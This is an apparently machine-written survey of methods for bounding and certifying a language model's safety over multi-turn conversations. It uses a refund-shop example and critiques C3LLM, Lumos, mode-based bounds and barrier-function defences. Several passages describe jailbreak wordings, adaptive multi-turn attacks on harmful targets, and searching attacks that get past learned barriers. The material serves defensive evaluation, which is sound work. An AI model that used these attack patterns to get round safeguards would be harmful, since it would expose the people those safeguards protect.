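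### Why a bound for one prompt does not cover a conversation

Each of these methods computes what can follow one prompt. The prompt for each reply contains the whole conversation so far, including the customer's latest message. Each new customer message therefore starts a new tree of possible continuations. The result of a look-up also starts a new tree, because it is added to the prompt.

Suppose the shop improves its assistant until BEAVER proves that the assistant promises Ana the toaster money with probability at most 0.1%. The assistant refuses, as expected. Ana then writes, "Your colleague approved this on the phone yesterday. When will I get the money?" The assistant might now reply, "By Friday." The 0.1% bound does not cover this reply, because it applies only to replies to her first message.

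Two prompts that ask for the same thing can produce very different output probabilities. Gross and colleagues found with LLMChecker that replacing "player" with a synonym such as "athlete" or "contestant" noticeably changed the probability of male-leaning text. Kapoor and colleagues put harmful requests into 18 standard wordings designed to get around refusals. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probability of a harmful response rose from 0.004 for the plain requests to 0.907 for the most effective wordings.

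The judge also has to take the conversation into account, because "By Friday" is a promise after Ana's question but not after "When does the sale end?" BEAVER's judge reads only the reply, so the shop would need to adapt it to each prompt. The shop would also have to include in the judge's input whether the payment program had recorded a refund, because the same reply would be true if it had.

The shop can't compute a bound for every possible second message, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ messages of 20 tokens. The language model's probabilities also don't determine which message a customer will send. The shop could estimate this from past conversations, but an adaptive customer may send a message that has never appeared in them. Multiplying one bound per turn would help only if each bound held after every possible history.

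A verifier does not have to check every history separately if each prompt describes only the current state. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) verified language models that choose actions in small simulated worlds, such as an icy grid that the model must cross without falling into a hole. Their prompts gave the model's current position but not how it got there, and they fixed the random seeds so that the same prompt always produced the same action. A grid with 16 squares therefore needs at most 16 prompts, and the model checker Storm can calculate the exact probability of falling in, however many moves the model makes.

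A shop could imitate this by replacing the chat box with buttons and giving the assistant only the current state of the refund model. With 25 reachable states and six buttons, there would be at most 150 prompts, if an ordinary program filled in the names and order numbers afterwards. BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt in its tests on short replies, so it could examine all 150 in about five hours. Any bounds it established would hold after every history, because the assistant would receive nothing from the history except the current state. However, the assistant would not have anything the customer had explained earlier, and the customer could tell it only what the buttons allowed.

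## Estimating risk from sampled conversations

The shop cannot compute a bound for every message a customer might send, but it can estimate how often whole conversations contain a violation. It draws conversations at random from a stated distribution, runs each one with the assistant, and has a judge decide whether it contains a violation. It then calculates an interval for the probability of a violation from the number of conversations that contain one. The method needs only the assistant's replies, so it also works with commercial models whose token probabilities are hidden.

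The distribution has to describe how users behave throughout a conversation. Replaying last month's chats is not enough, because if the new assistant asks for an order number where the old one asked for an email address, the customer's recorded answer no longer fits. The shop therefore needs a rule for choosing the customer's first message and another for choosing each later one. Together with the assistant's own randomness, these rules give every possible conversation a probability. The shop wants to know the probability that a conversation drawn this way contains at least one violation.

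### How many conversations are enough?

Suppose the judge finds 3 violations in 50 independently drawn conversations. A true violation rate of 50% would almost never produce so few, so the shop can rule it out. The Clopper–Pearson method uses this reasoning to calculate an interval. For 95% confidence, the upper end is the rate at which 3 or fewer violations would occur with probability 2.5%, and the lower end is the rate at which 3 or more would occur with the same probability. The interval runs from 1.3% to 16.5%. If the shop repeated the whole procedure many times, at least 95% of its intervals would contain the true rate.

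When there are no violations, the lower end is zero and only the upper end matters. The shop can then allow the whole 5% chance of error on that side, which gives a one-sided bound. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of 1,000 clean conversations in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. The bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003

With 95% confidence, the violation rate is therefore at most about 0.3%. That still allows 3,000 violations in a million conversations.

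| Clean conversations in the sample | One-sided 95% upper bound | Violations the bound allows per million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean conversations. The 3.6% given earlier for 100 clean conversations is higher because it is the upper end of a two-sided interval. A single violation in 1,000 conversations would raise the bound from 0.30% to 0.47%. The shop must also fix the sample size in advance, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if it keeps sampling until the interval looks good.

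### C3LLM

*How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to conversations in which a user tries to obtain dangerous information. The researchers presented their framework, C3LLM, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Their main experiments cover 68 scenarios from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Of these scenarios, 28 are about chemical and biological weapons and 40 are about cybercrime. Each scenario has one harmful target. Three language models wrote related but less harmful queries, and the researchers kept 100 per scenario.

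Each set of queries forms a graph in which two queries are linked if their similarity in meaning, as measured by a standard language tool, is between 0.4 and 0.8. Linked queries are therefore related but not near-duplicates.

A Markov chain then chooses five queries from the graph. Its state includes the current query and those already used, so it never repeats one. Some paths run out of unused queries before the fifth message, and the distribution excludes them.

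Wang and colleagues drew conversations in four ways:

| Method | How it chooses the five queries |
|---|---|
| Random | It picks any unused query each time, whether or not the queries are linked. |
| Path | It picks the last query at random, then works backwards along the links. |
| Path to target | It does the same, but the last query must be similar to the harmful target. |
| Adaptive | It starts at random and follows the links forwards. After an answer it favours queries closer to the target, and after a refusal it favours more distant ones, with weights of 2.5 to 1. |

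In the main experiments, the random method also has an attack layer, which modifies each query with probability 0.2 to make a refusal less likely.

The researchers ran 50 conversations with each of six models for every scenario and method. GPT-4o judged the replies, and a conversation counted as a violation if any reply revealed the harmful target. The table gives the cybercrime results, and each entry shows the median lower and upper bounds of the 95% intervals across the 40 scenarios.

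| Model | Random, with attack layer | Path | Path to target | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7% | 0–11% | 0–11% | 0–7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3–21% | 12–37% | 20–47% | 20–47% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9–31% | 23–51% | 31–60% | 32–61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37–66% | 26–55% | 43–72% | 39–68% |
| Mistral Large | 65–89% | 40–69% | 53–81% | 57–83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72–94% | 47–75% | 54–81% | 54–81% |

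In the chemical and biological scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 had a median interval of 0–11% with every method, while DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large reached 55–82% with the random method. Wang and colleagues attribute Nova Premier's low rates largely to built-in guardrails that block unsafe content. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current models.

The conversations were also short. In one scenario, the researchers varied the number of queries from one to nine. Longer conversations generally raised the bounds for Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude. The bounds for gpt-oss changed only slightly, and Mistral's were already high for short conversations.

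Medians of the interval endpoints are convenient for comparing models, but they do not form a 95% interval for any quantity. The main experiments also produced 272 separate intervals per model. At 95% confidence, up to about 14 of these could be expected to miss the true rate.

### High and low bounds

A high lower bound is strong evidence of risk. For DeepSeek-R1 with the random method, the median lower bound of 72% corresponds to 42 or 43 violations in 50 conversations, so dangerous replies were common. The result is also relevant to more skilful users, because someone who can choose the most effective of these conversations will succeed at least as often as someone who draws one at random.

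A low lower bound may mean only that the sample was small or that the distribution missed the model's weaknesses, so it does not show that a model is safe. With 50 conversations, even a model that never fails gets an upper bound of 7%, so Nova Premier's results with the random and adaptive methods were the best possible for that sample size. The choice of distribution can matter just as much. For Claude Sonnet 4, the median lower bound was 3% with the random method and 20% with the adaptive method, although both drew on the same 100 queries per scenario.

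Wang and colleagues argue that tests with fixed messages can seriously underestimate risk. They compared their lower bounds with the results of two such tests, one that sent each query separately and one that sent 20 prepared conversations of five queries each. Their lower bound was more than 5 percentage points above the violation rate for separate queries in 1,078 of 1,632 cases. This is unsurprising, since a five-query conversation gives the model five chances to fail. The lower bound exceeded the rate for prepared conversations by that much in only 173 cases. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that neither test is directly comparable with theirs. The clearer advantage of sampling is that it comes with a stated uncertainty and covers far more conversations. The random method can produce about 9 billion sequences from 100 queries before the attack layer changes any of them.

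### Lumos, a language for certificates

Each new certificate of this kind normally needs its own sampling program, and a small mistake in that program can change what the certificate covers. In December 2025, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, introduced a programming language for the task. Their multi-turn example is a three-turn version of C3LLM's path method:

1. The program declares a graph of questions and the links between them.
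2. The command estimateProb sets the confidence level, the number of samples and the method for calculating the interval.
3. The program draws one question from the whole graph, a second from those linked to the first, and a third from the unused ones linked to the second.
4. It sends the questions to the model in turn, adding the conversation so far to each new prompt.
5. The command toEstimate records whether a judge rated all three replies safe.

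Lumos repeats steps 3 to 5 from scratch for each sample, then calculates the interval for the probability of a safe conversation. The shop would subtract both ends from 1 to get the risk. To make the user adaptive, a programmer mainly changes the lines that choose the next question.

Writing the distribution as a program also shows differences that are easy to miss in a verbal description. The Lumos example builds the path from the first question forwards, whereas C3LLM builds it from the last question backwards. If every available choice is equally likely at each step, the two procedures can produce the same paths but generally with different probabilities.

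Chaudhary and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write certification programs from plain-language descriptions, in both Lumos and Python. After refining the descriptions up to three times, they judged all the Lumos programs correct. The Lumos programs were about half as long as the Python versions. They found unnecessary statistical code in the Python scripts for two multi-turn tests, and they call it "incorrect" in one place and "possibly erroneous" in another.

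Both scripts print an interval computed with the correct Clopper–Pearson formula. They also contain a misplaced calculation whose result they don't use. It gives the range in which the number of safe conversations would usually fall if the observed rate were the true rate, which is not a confidence interval for the true rate.

A more serious fault is that the adaptive script can run out of permitted questions. After an answer, the next question must be closer to the harmful target, and after a refusal it must be further away. If no such question is available, the script ends the conversation before the three turns that the description requires, but still counts it as safe if the replies so far were safe. On the example's seven-question graph, a model that answered everything would reach such a dead end in about 36% of conversations. The Lumos program that Claude wrote for this test can reach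 the same dead ends, although the researchers judged it correct. But Lumos treats a draw from an empty set as an error, so the programmer would find out about the problem. This error check is a better argument for a dedicated language than the unused calculation.

### Who chooses the conversations?

C3LLM's percentages apply to people who pursue a harmful target using queries from a particular list, so they don't show how often ordinary users receive dangerous replies. How the list was made may also have affected the ranking of the models. DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large were two of the three models that wrote the queries, and they also had the highest violation rates. This could be a coincidence, or a model may be more willing to answer questions phrased in its own style. The study did not test for this.

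Wang and colleagues reply to the general concern by pointing out that their framework accepts other distributions. They also argue that a guarantee covering every conversation would not help to compare models, because in a large enough space one can find a harmful conversation for any model, so every model would fail.

The refund shop would need at least two distributions, one for ordinary customers and one for people trying to cheat it. If one customer in 10,000 is a cheat, a single mixed sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. With separate samples, the shop can estimate the violation rate in each group and weight the two rates by the groups' sizes.

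Most of C3LLM's simulated users do not react to the model, because the random and path methods choose all five queries before the conversation starts. The adaptive method reacts only to whether the model refused, while a real customer could read an answer and exploit a detail in it. Reacting to refusals also made little difference in the cybercrime tests, where the adaptive results were close to those of the path-to-target method. One likely reason is that refusals were fairly uncommon. Claude Sonnet 4 refused about 15% of queries and gpt-oss about 20%, so on most turns the adaptive method favoured queries closer to the target.

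The framework can accommodate a more responsive user. Wang and colleagues suggest that a second language model could adapt the queries to the conversation, if the certificate includes that model in the sampling process. The result would cover users who behave like the second model, but not users who are better at finding weaknesses. Liu and colleagues instead seek a bound that holds for the worst user within set limits.

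### When the judge is wrong

Like the bounds for a single prompt, the Clopper–Pearson interval is about the judge's verdicts. Suppose the true violation rate is *q*. The judge detects a share *s* of the conversations with violations and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others. The rate of flagged conversations is then:

flagged rate = s × q + f × (1 − q)

If one refund conversation in 1,000 contains a violation, and the judge detects 90% of violations but wrongly flags 2% of clean conversations, the judge will flag about 2.1% of all conversations, or 21 times the true rate. A larger sample would narrow the interval around this estimate without correcting the error.

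If the judge misses violations, the certificate understates the risk. When the judge flags nothing in 1,000 conversations, the flagged rate is at most 0.3% with 95% confidence. But if the judge detects only half of all violations, the true rate could be as high as 0.6%. If it never recognises one kind of false promise, even three million clean results would provide no information about how often that kind occurs.

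False alarms affect high lower bounds less than low ones. Even if GPT-4o had wrongly flagged 10% of harmless conversations, a lower bound of 72% would fall only to about 69%. A false-alarm rate of 3% could reduce Claude Sonnet 4's lower bound of 3% to zero. Wang and colleagues cite earlier studies that used language models as judges but do not report how accurate GPT-4o was on their conversations.

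Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that certificates are sensitive to the judge's accuracy. They regard building better judges as a separate research problem and note that Lumos users can switch to a better judge when one appears. That is reasonable for the designers of a programming language, but anyone relying on a particular certificate still needs to know its judge's error rates.

The shop could remove most false alarms by having staff read every flagged conversation, about 21 in a sample of 1,000. Missed violations are harder to rule out. To show with 95% confidence that at most one unflagged conversation in 1,000 contains a violation, staff would have to read about 3,000 unflagged conversations and find no violations.

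### After an update

The calculation assumes that every sampled conversation comes from the same process. Lumos therefore requires outside tools, including the judge, to keep nothing from one sample to the next and to stay the same during sampling. For example, a judge that is a language model must start a new session for each sample. The assistant must also stay the same. If its provider replaces the underlying model halfway through, the shop gets a mixture of results from two systems.

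The certificate covers only the version that was sampled. Its interval doesn't bound how differently an updated version might behave, so the shop has to draw a new sample after an update. Reusing the same Lumos program saves little computing time, because calls to the language model took 99% of the running time in the researchers' tests. Repeating C3LLM's main experiments for one model would take 68,000 replies.

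As with greedy decoding, results for one way of choosing tokens do not carry over to another. Chaudhary and colleagues combined Lumos with BEAVER, the tool that computes bounds for a single prompt, to test whether models reveal private email addresses. They ran ten tests with 50 sampled prompts each. For Qwen3-4B, the average bounds on the probability of keeping the address private were 52% and 76%. When they instead drew one reply per prompt with the model's default settings, the interval was 94% to 99%. They explain that the second result applies only to the default way of choosing tokens, whereas BEAVER considers all possible replies.

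## Bounding the worst case over many turns

Certificates from sampled conversations cover users who behave like the sample. A customer who wants a refund she isn't owed reads each reply, notices what worked and tries more of it. To cover her, a verifier treats the conversation as a game. In each turn the user picks a message, knowing everything said so far, and the language model draws a reply at random. The user wins if any of the first *k* turns breaks a rule. The verifier wants the assistant's chance of surviving against the best possible player:

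ρₖ = lowest value, over all permitted users, of P(turns 1 to k are all safe)

The worst case can be far from the average, as an example with invented numbers shows. In an ordinary conversation, the shop's assistant avoids falsely promising a refund with probability 0.99 per turn. Once a customer claims that a colleague approved her refund, the probability falls to 0.95 in every later turn. Over ten turns, the probability of no false promise is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, if the customer never makes this claim. If an adaptive user makes it in her first message, the probability is 0.99 × 0.95⁹, or about 0.62. If few customers in the shop's test data make the claim, the measured rate will be close to 99% per turn, which doesn't indicate how low the probability is for an adaptive user.

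### The basic bound

Let *p* be the lowest probability of staying safe for one more turn, over every safe state the conversation can be in and every message the user may send. In the example, *p* is 0.95. If Sₜ means that turn *t* is safe, the chain rule of probability gives:

P(S₁ ∧ … ∧ Sₖ) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × … × P(Sₖ | S₁ ∧ … ∧ Sₖ₋₁) ≥ pᵏ

Each factor is the probability of staying safe for one turn after a conversation that has been safe so far. It is at least *p* whatever path the conversation took, so the turns don't have to be independent. With *p* at 0.95, this gives the bounds mentioned earlier of 0.60 for ten turns and 0.36 for 20. The exact ten-turn figure in the example is 0.62 because the first turn is safer than the rest. For 50 turns the bound is 0.08. A shop that wanted a 99.9% chance of staying safe over 20 turns would need a *p* of 0.99995, which allows one violation in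 20,000 turns even in the assistant's weakest state.

The requirement that *p* hold from every safe state is hard to meet. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) attributes many failures in long conversations to accumulated context rather than to single prompts that the model handles badly. A rate measured on fresh conversations is therefore a poor substitute for *p*.

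Without further assumptions, no guarantee of safety over *k* turns can be better than pᵏ, where *p* is the guaranteed probability of staying safe in each turn. Liu and colleagues prove this with a system that ignores the user and stays safe with probability *p* in each turn, independently of the others. Its chance of staying safe for all *k* turns is exactly pᵏ. In their framework, Multi-Turn Certified Robustness, they try to get a better bound for real systems by assuming that conversations have some structure.

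### Conversation modes

The framework represents a conversation by an *embedding*, a list of numbers computed from the whole history so that similar conversations lie close together. Part of the embedding space is safe and the rest is unsafe. A *mode* is a region of this space. In a shop's dialogue system, the modes might correspond roughly to delivery questions, refund requests and complaints. Liu and colleagues find their modes by automatic clustering and do not claim that these modes match human categories.

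The idea is that an assistant may be very reliable while the conversation stays in one mode and less reliable when it moves to another. In their worked example, a turn within a mode is safe with probability at least 0.98, and a turn that changes the mode is safe with probability at least 0.7. A 20-turn conversation with three changes has 17 turns within modes, so the *compositional bound* is:

0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³ ≈ 0.243

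The example compares this with a basic bound of 0.9²⁰, or about 0.122. The improvement depends on both numbers. If *p* were 0.95, the basic bound would be 0.358, and anyone using the modes would get a worse result than someone who ignored them. The number of mode changes matters even more:

| Mode changes in 20 turns | Compositional bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.477 |
| 3 | 0.243 |
| 5 | 0.124 |
| 10 | 0.023 |
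| 20 | 0.0008 |

With six or more mode changes, the bound falls below 0.122. An ordinary customer can make that many by switching between questions about her kettle, a delivery and her account. The general theorem allows for this by taking the worst sequence of modes that the system permits, but if every change is possible, that sequence may change mode in every turn. The formal model restricts the user only by limiting her to small edits of reference messages, which largely fix the topic in advance. This restriction doesn't apply to a user who writes her own messages. The shop could limit the changes itself by using a program that computes the mode after each turn and hands the customer to an employee at the fourth change.

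The numbers in the example also conflict with the framework's definitions. *p* covers every turn, including those that change the mode, so it can't be higher than the probability of staying safe during a change. If that probability is 0.7, *p* is at most 0.7 and the basic bound is at most 0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.0008. Using modes would then improve the bound far more than the example suggests, if changes are rare. If the user changes mode in every turn, the compositional bound would also fall to 0.0008.

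### Safety persistence

The other structural assumption concerns the *safety margin*, the distance between the conversation's current state and the unsafe region. An assistant that has just refused a refund firmly would presumably have a larger margin than one that has written "I'll see what I can do." A system has (α, β)-*safety persistence* if, from every safe state and for every permitted user, the next turn meets two conditions with probability at least β:

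- The new state is safe.
- The new margin is at least 1 − α times the old one.

If α is 0.2, for instance, the margin may shrink by at most a fifth. The argument for pᵏ then gives a bound of βᵏ. Liu and colleagues present this as an improvement when β is greater than *p*. In their example β is 0.98 and *p* is 0.9, so the assistant can talk for five turns with at least a 90% chance of staying safe, compared with one turn under the basic bound.

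β can't be greater than *p*, because staying safe while keeping most of the margin is a stricter requirement than staying safe. For example, if the assistant stays safe with probability 0.9 in its weakest state, it can't stay safe and keep most of its margin with probability 0.98 in that same state. The bound βᵏ is therefore never better than pᵏ.

The reported results nevertheless show a gain for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, with a β of 0.79 and a *p* of 0.78, which give five-turn bounds of 0.31 and 0.29. The gain comes from two inconsistent estimates of how often a turn is safe. To estimate β, the researchers sampled 100 pairs of a state and a message for each mode, and set α so that about 95% of the safe outcomes kept enough margin. They then calculated the share of samples that were safe and kept enough margin, and lowered it to allow for sampling error. Before that reduction, β is about 95% of the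 share of safe samples, so a final β of 0.79 means that at least 83% of the samples were safe, more than the 78% used for *p*. If 0.79 is a valid value for β, it is also a valid lower bound on *p*, and the basic bound rises to 0.31 as well.

A formula that combines modes with persistence has a similar problem. It simplifies to the compositional bound multiplied by β once for each mode change, so it can't exceed that bound. But the reported values for five turns are 0.36 for the combined formula and 0.34 for modes alone. The printed algorithm would give 0.31 for both. It starts every mode except the initial one at zero and later takes the minimum over modes, so its combined bound is always zero and it falls back on βᵏ. The published figures must come from code or estimates that differ from the printed method.

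### The reported figures

Liu and colleagues applied the framework to six language models, all now old. The table shows four of them. The last column gives the share of 100 test conversations that stayed safe when a simulated user gradually led up to a harmful request.

| Model | Turns | Reported bound | Basic bound pᵏ | Stayed safe in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 78% |
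| GPT-4o | 10 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 74% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 58% |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 5 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 55% |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 10 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 38% |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 22% |
| Vicuna-7B | 5 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 46% |
| Vicuna-7B | 10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 30% |

Even if these bounds are correct, they are too low to be reassuring. They still decay exponentially, though more slowly than the basic bound. The LLaMA-2 values almost exactly match a constant 81.5% per turn, compared with 78% for the basic bound. Using eight modes instead of four lowered the five-turn bound to 0.25, below the basic bound, because the modes overlapped and the formula penalizes overlap.

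In every setting, the tested safety was above the reported bound. Liu and colleagues take this as confirmation, but it is weak support because a worst-case bound should lie below the result for almost any particular user. A result below the bound would have counted strongly against it. The simulated users also followed prepared sequences of messages with random typing errors added, so they did not adapt to the model's replies. The researchers acknowledge that this makes the simulated users weaker than the attackers they imitate.

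### What the certificate covers

The formal guarantee covers only small character edits to a reference message. The main experiments allowed five edits, enough to turn "I want my money back" into "I wnat my mony back". Allowing more edits weakens the guarantee. For LLaMA-2 over five turns, the reported bound was 0.49 with three edits, 0.36 with five and 0.24 with seven. A bound for users who rephrase freely would need a different way of certifying single turns, which the framework could use but does not provide.

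Even for five edits, the experiments do not establish a worst case. Safety within a mode is defined as the lowest probability of a safe reply over every state in the mode and every permitted message. Liu and colleagues estimate it as the share of safe replies to 100 randomly altered prompts per mode, which is an average. A 40-character message has about five quadrillion variants with exactly five substitutions. If one variant in 10,000 always made the assistant promise a refund, the true lowest probability would be zero, and an adaptive user would need to find only one such variant. A test of 100 random variants would miss the problem 99% of the time.

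The paper calls this step *randomised smoothing*. That technique normally certifies a modified system, which answers many random variants of a prompt and takes a majority vote. A theorem then converts the size of the majority into a guarantee. Measuring the share of safe answers from an unmodified system gives no such guarantee.

Other steps also have gaps. The theorem requires the modes to cover every safe state, but in the experiments each mode's boundary excludes a tenth of the conversations in its cluster. The clustering used 500 safe conversations, and Liu and colleagues note that a hostile user may reach states unlike any of them. The embedding may also assign almost the same numbers to conversations that need different treatment, such as one in which the customer has proved her identity and one in which she hasn't.

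The judge counted a reply as unsafe if it contained a term from a list of suspicious ones, such as "how to make", and no phrase from a list of refusals. A reply explaining how to make a return would therefore count as unsafe. Replacing this judge with a trained classifier changed the five-turn bound for LLaMA-2 only from 0.36 to 0.33.

The proof of pᵏ and the advice to look for the assistant's weakest state are both sound. But the published percentages are better read as rough estimates for users who make random typing errors than as certificates against an adaptive user.

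### Barrier functions

A bound of pᵏ stops decaying only if *p* is 1. Control engineers have a method for proving this about robots and vehicles, whose condition changes continuously. It uses a *barrier function*, a score *b* that is zero or more in every state the designer accepts and negative in every state the designer wants to exclude. In a system that moves in steps, the controller may make a move only if the score afterwards satisfies:

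b(next state) ≥ (1 − a) × b(current state), where 0 < a ≤ 1

At each step, the score can fall by at most a fixed fraction *a* of its current value. After *k* steps it is at least (1 − a)ᵏ times its starting value, so a score that starts nonnegative stays nonnegative. A system that starts in the safe set therefore stays there for any number of steps, a property called *forward invariance*.

The shop could use this to limit goodwill credits to £50 per customer. It would define *b* as £50 minus the credit granted so far. With *a* = 0.5, the program that issues credits can grant at most £25 in the first turn. If it does, it can grant at most £12.50 in the next turn and £6.25 in the one after. The total stays below £50 however many turns the conversation lasts. Setting *a* to 1 would let the program grant the whole £50 in the first turn. A smaller value forces it to slow down early, which matters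 more for a car approaching a wall than for a program that issues credits.

This proof depends on three facts about the example. The score measures exactly what the shop cares about. The program can calculate the effect of a credit before granting it. Whatever the customer writes, the program can always satisfy the condition by granting nothing. The proof doesn't use probabilities, so the guarantee is as strong after 1,000 turns as after one.

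### A neural barrier for dialogue

The shop can't write down such a score for whether a conversation is drifting towards harm. *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu, Robey and Liu, 2025) proposes learning one. The method represents the conversation as a state, learns from recorded dialogues how that state changes with each turn, and then trains a neural network as the barrier function. During a live conversation, the network estimates whether the user's latest message would push the state into the unsafe region, and a filter stops the message if so. The aim is *invariant safety*, the conversational version of forward invariance. Hu and colleagues report stronger protection than existing guardrails and a better balance between safety and helpfulness.

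In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) tested the released barrier independently, although they were comparing it with their own defence. They used it to protect Llama 3.1 8B and ran seven kinds of multi-turn attack, each aimed at 120 harmful targets. An attack counted as successful if any of its attempts at a target worked. The average success rate across the seven kinds was 74.9% without a defence, 50.6% with the barrier and 14.5% with their own defence.

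The average covers large differences between kinds of attack. The barrier reduced one kind from 86.7% to 7.5% and another from 45.0% to 7.5%, but it left two others above 85%. Whether the barrier was trained on a kind of attack does not explain these differences. Two of the seven kinds had supplied its training data, and one of these fell to 7.5%, while the other fell only from 74.2% to 60.0%. The barrier also lowered the share of harmless requests that the model answered fully, from 93.0% to 87.5%.

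The test was demanding because Hu and colleagues had trained the barrier on conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model whose replies may move a conversation differently, and Miah and colleagues did not retrain it for Llama. A barrier trained on Llama might do better. But a company would then have to retrain the barrier each time it changed its language model, and an invariance guarantee is of little use if most attacks still succeed after such a change.

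### Steering the model token by token

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, apply a barrier inside the language model instead of filtering messages. Their system, BarrierSteer, works on the model's activations as it writes each token. It has three stages:

1. Tran and colleagues run the model on queries and responses that carry a "safe" or "unsafe" label, and record the activations at one layer.
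2. They train small neural networks to give the safe activations a score of zero or more and the unsafe ones a negative score.
3. While the model writes a reply, BarrierSteer checks the score at every token. If the score is negative, it makes the smallest change to the activations that satisfies the barrier condition.

Here the condition takes the form that engineers use for continuous movement:

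∇b(h) · u + α b(h) ≥ 0

In this formula, *h* stands for the current activations, *u* for their change from one token to the next, and ∇b(h) for the direction in which the score rises fastest. The product ∇b(h) · u is approximately the resulting change in the score. If the score is −1 and α is 0.01, the score must rise by at least 0.01 with the next token. A larger α requires a faster return to the safe set. Because the smallest sufficient change has a simple formula, each correction takes about 2.4 milliseconds, compared with 140 to 191 milliseconds for the closest earlier method.

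Several barriers can work together. Tran and colleagues trained one for each of 14 categories of harm and merged them into a single score:

B(h) = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κb₁(h)) + … + e^(−κb₁₄(h)))

When the constant κ is large, the merged score is just below the smallest separate score, so if the merged score is at least zero, every separate score is too. On Qwen2-1.5B, a small model, 22.8% of replies were harmful without steering, compared with an average of 4.7% with a single barrier and 0.9% with all 14 merged. A shop could in principle add a barrier against false promises without retraining the others.

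The results against attackers depend on whether the attack responds to the defence. The table compares nine kinds of prepared attack with one that searches for weaknesses in the defended model. BarrierSteer's training data included the nine prepared kinds, aimed at different harmful requests from those in the test, but excluded the searching attack.

| Model | Prepared attacks, without → with BarrierSteer | Searching attack, without → with BarrierSteer |
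|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% |

A developer who tested Gemma with only the prepared attacks would have seen a perfect score, but the searching attack succeeded more than half the time on average. Its success rate had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points across training runs.

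Stronger steering blocks more attacks but has side effects. Raising α from 0.01 to 1 on Qwen2-1.5B reduced the success of the searching attack from 25% to 3%. It also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 29% to 77% and lowered the score on a general knowledge test from 56% to 38%. Tran and colleagues describe the weaker setting as preserving the models' abilities. This is roughly true of three models, but Qwen's score on school mathematics problems fell from 24.9% to 13.0% at that setting.

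### What learning the barrier and the dynamics costs

Tran and colleagues prove that each correction satisfies the barrier condition, and that the learned safe set is therefore locally invariant. The proof assumes that the activations change according to a simple one-step approximation. They add that the result depends on the barriers capturing the intended idea of safety and gives no strict worst-case guarantee for the text. Their account accurately describes what can still be proved without the facts that the goodwill-credit proof relies on.

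With a learned score, the proof shows only that the conversation stays in states that a neural network classifies as safe. Those classifications may be wrong, and training examples provide evidence of their accuracy only for similar conversations. In BarrierSteer's training data, each label applies to a whole response, so the harmless opening words of a harmful response also count as unsafe. Each example pairs one query with one response, so the data do not show how harm develops over many turns.

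When the dynamics are learned, the filter relies on a prediction of where a message will take the conversation. If engineers knew that the prediction never overestimated the score by more than *e*, they could restore the guarantee by requiring the predicted score to exceed the limit by at least *e*. Recorded conversations can show the typical error, but the proof requires the largest error over every message a user might send, and an adaptive user has reason to look for the messages where the prediction is most wrong.

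A permitted move is still easy to find in dialogue, because an assistant can refuse or hand over the conversation in almost any state. Exact barriers are therefore attractive for the refund shop wherever ordinary programs record the relevant quantity, such as the credit granted or the number of refunds on an order. A learned barrier can screen the remaining text, but the shop has to allow for its errors. If the barrier keeps each turn safe with probability at least 0.99 from every safe state, the probability that 20 turns all stay safe is at least 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. The shop would also have to show that the 0.99 bound holds in states that only a hostile user would reach.

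## What cannot be proved about open-ended conversation

Even a better verifier might not be able to prove that the refund assistant never says anything harmful, whatever the customer writes. The calculation may be too large or even impossible, a hostile user may be able to get past any safeguard of a certain kind, and nobody has written down exactly what "harmful" means. There are published theorems about the first two problems, but each theorem's assumptions limit what it rules out.

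### A finite problem that is too large

A language model on a real computer is finite. It stores each number in a fixed number of bits and reads at most a fixed number of tokens at once, its *context window*. The question "Can any conversation that fits in the window lead the assistant to promise a false refund?" is therefore *decidable*, because a program that tried every possible text would eventually find the answer. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 100,000, the number of possible texts has about 470,000 digits, which is too many to try them all.

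Complexity theory studies whether a cleverer method could work for every model. The usual test case is *emptiness*, the problem of deciding whether there is any text for which a given transformer (the kind of neural network behind most language models) outputs "yes" rather than "no". If "yes" means that the assistant breaks a rule after that conversation, the assistant never breaks the rule exactly when no such text exists.

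In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied this question with a limit on text length. For the transformers that theorists usually study, the problem is NP-complete if its size includes the full length of the text. Running the transformer on a proposed violation is a quick way to check it, but no known method always finds a violation quickly. Solvers handle many large NP-complete problems, so this result doesn't rule out a proof for one particular model. But verification tools have made progress mainly on simpler networks without attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different parts of a text.

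### The EXPSPACE result and its assumptions

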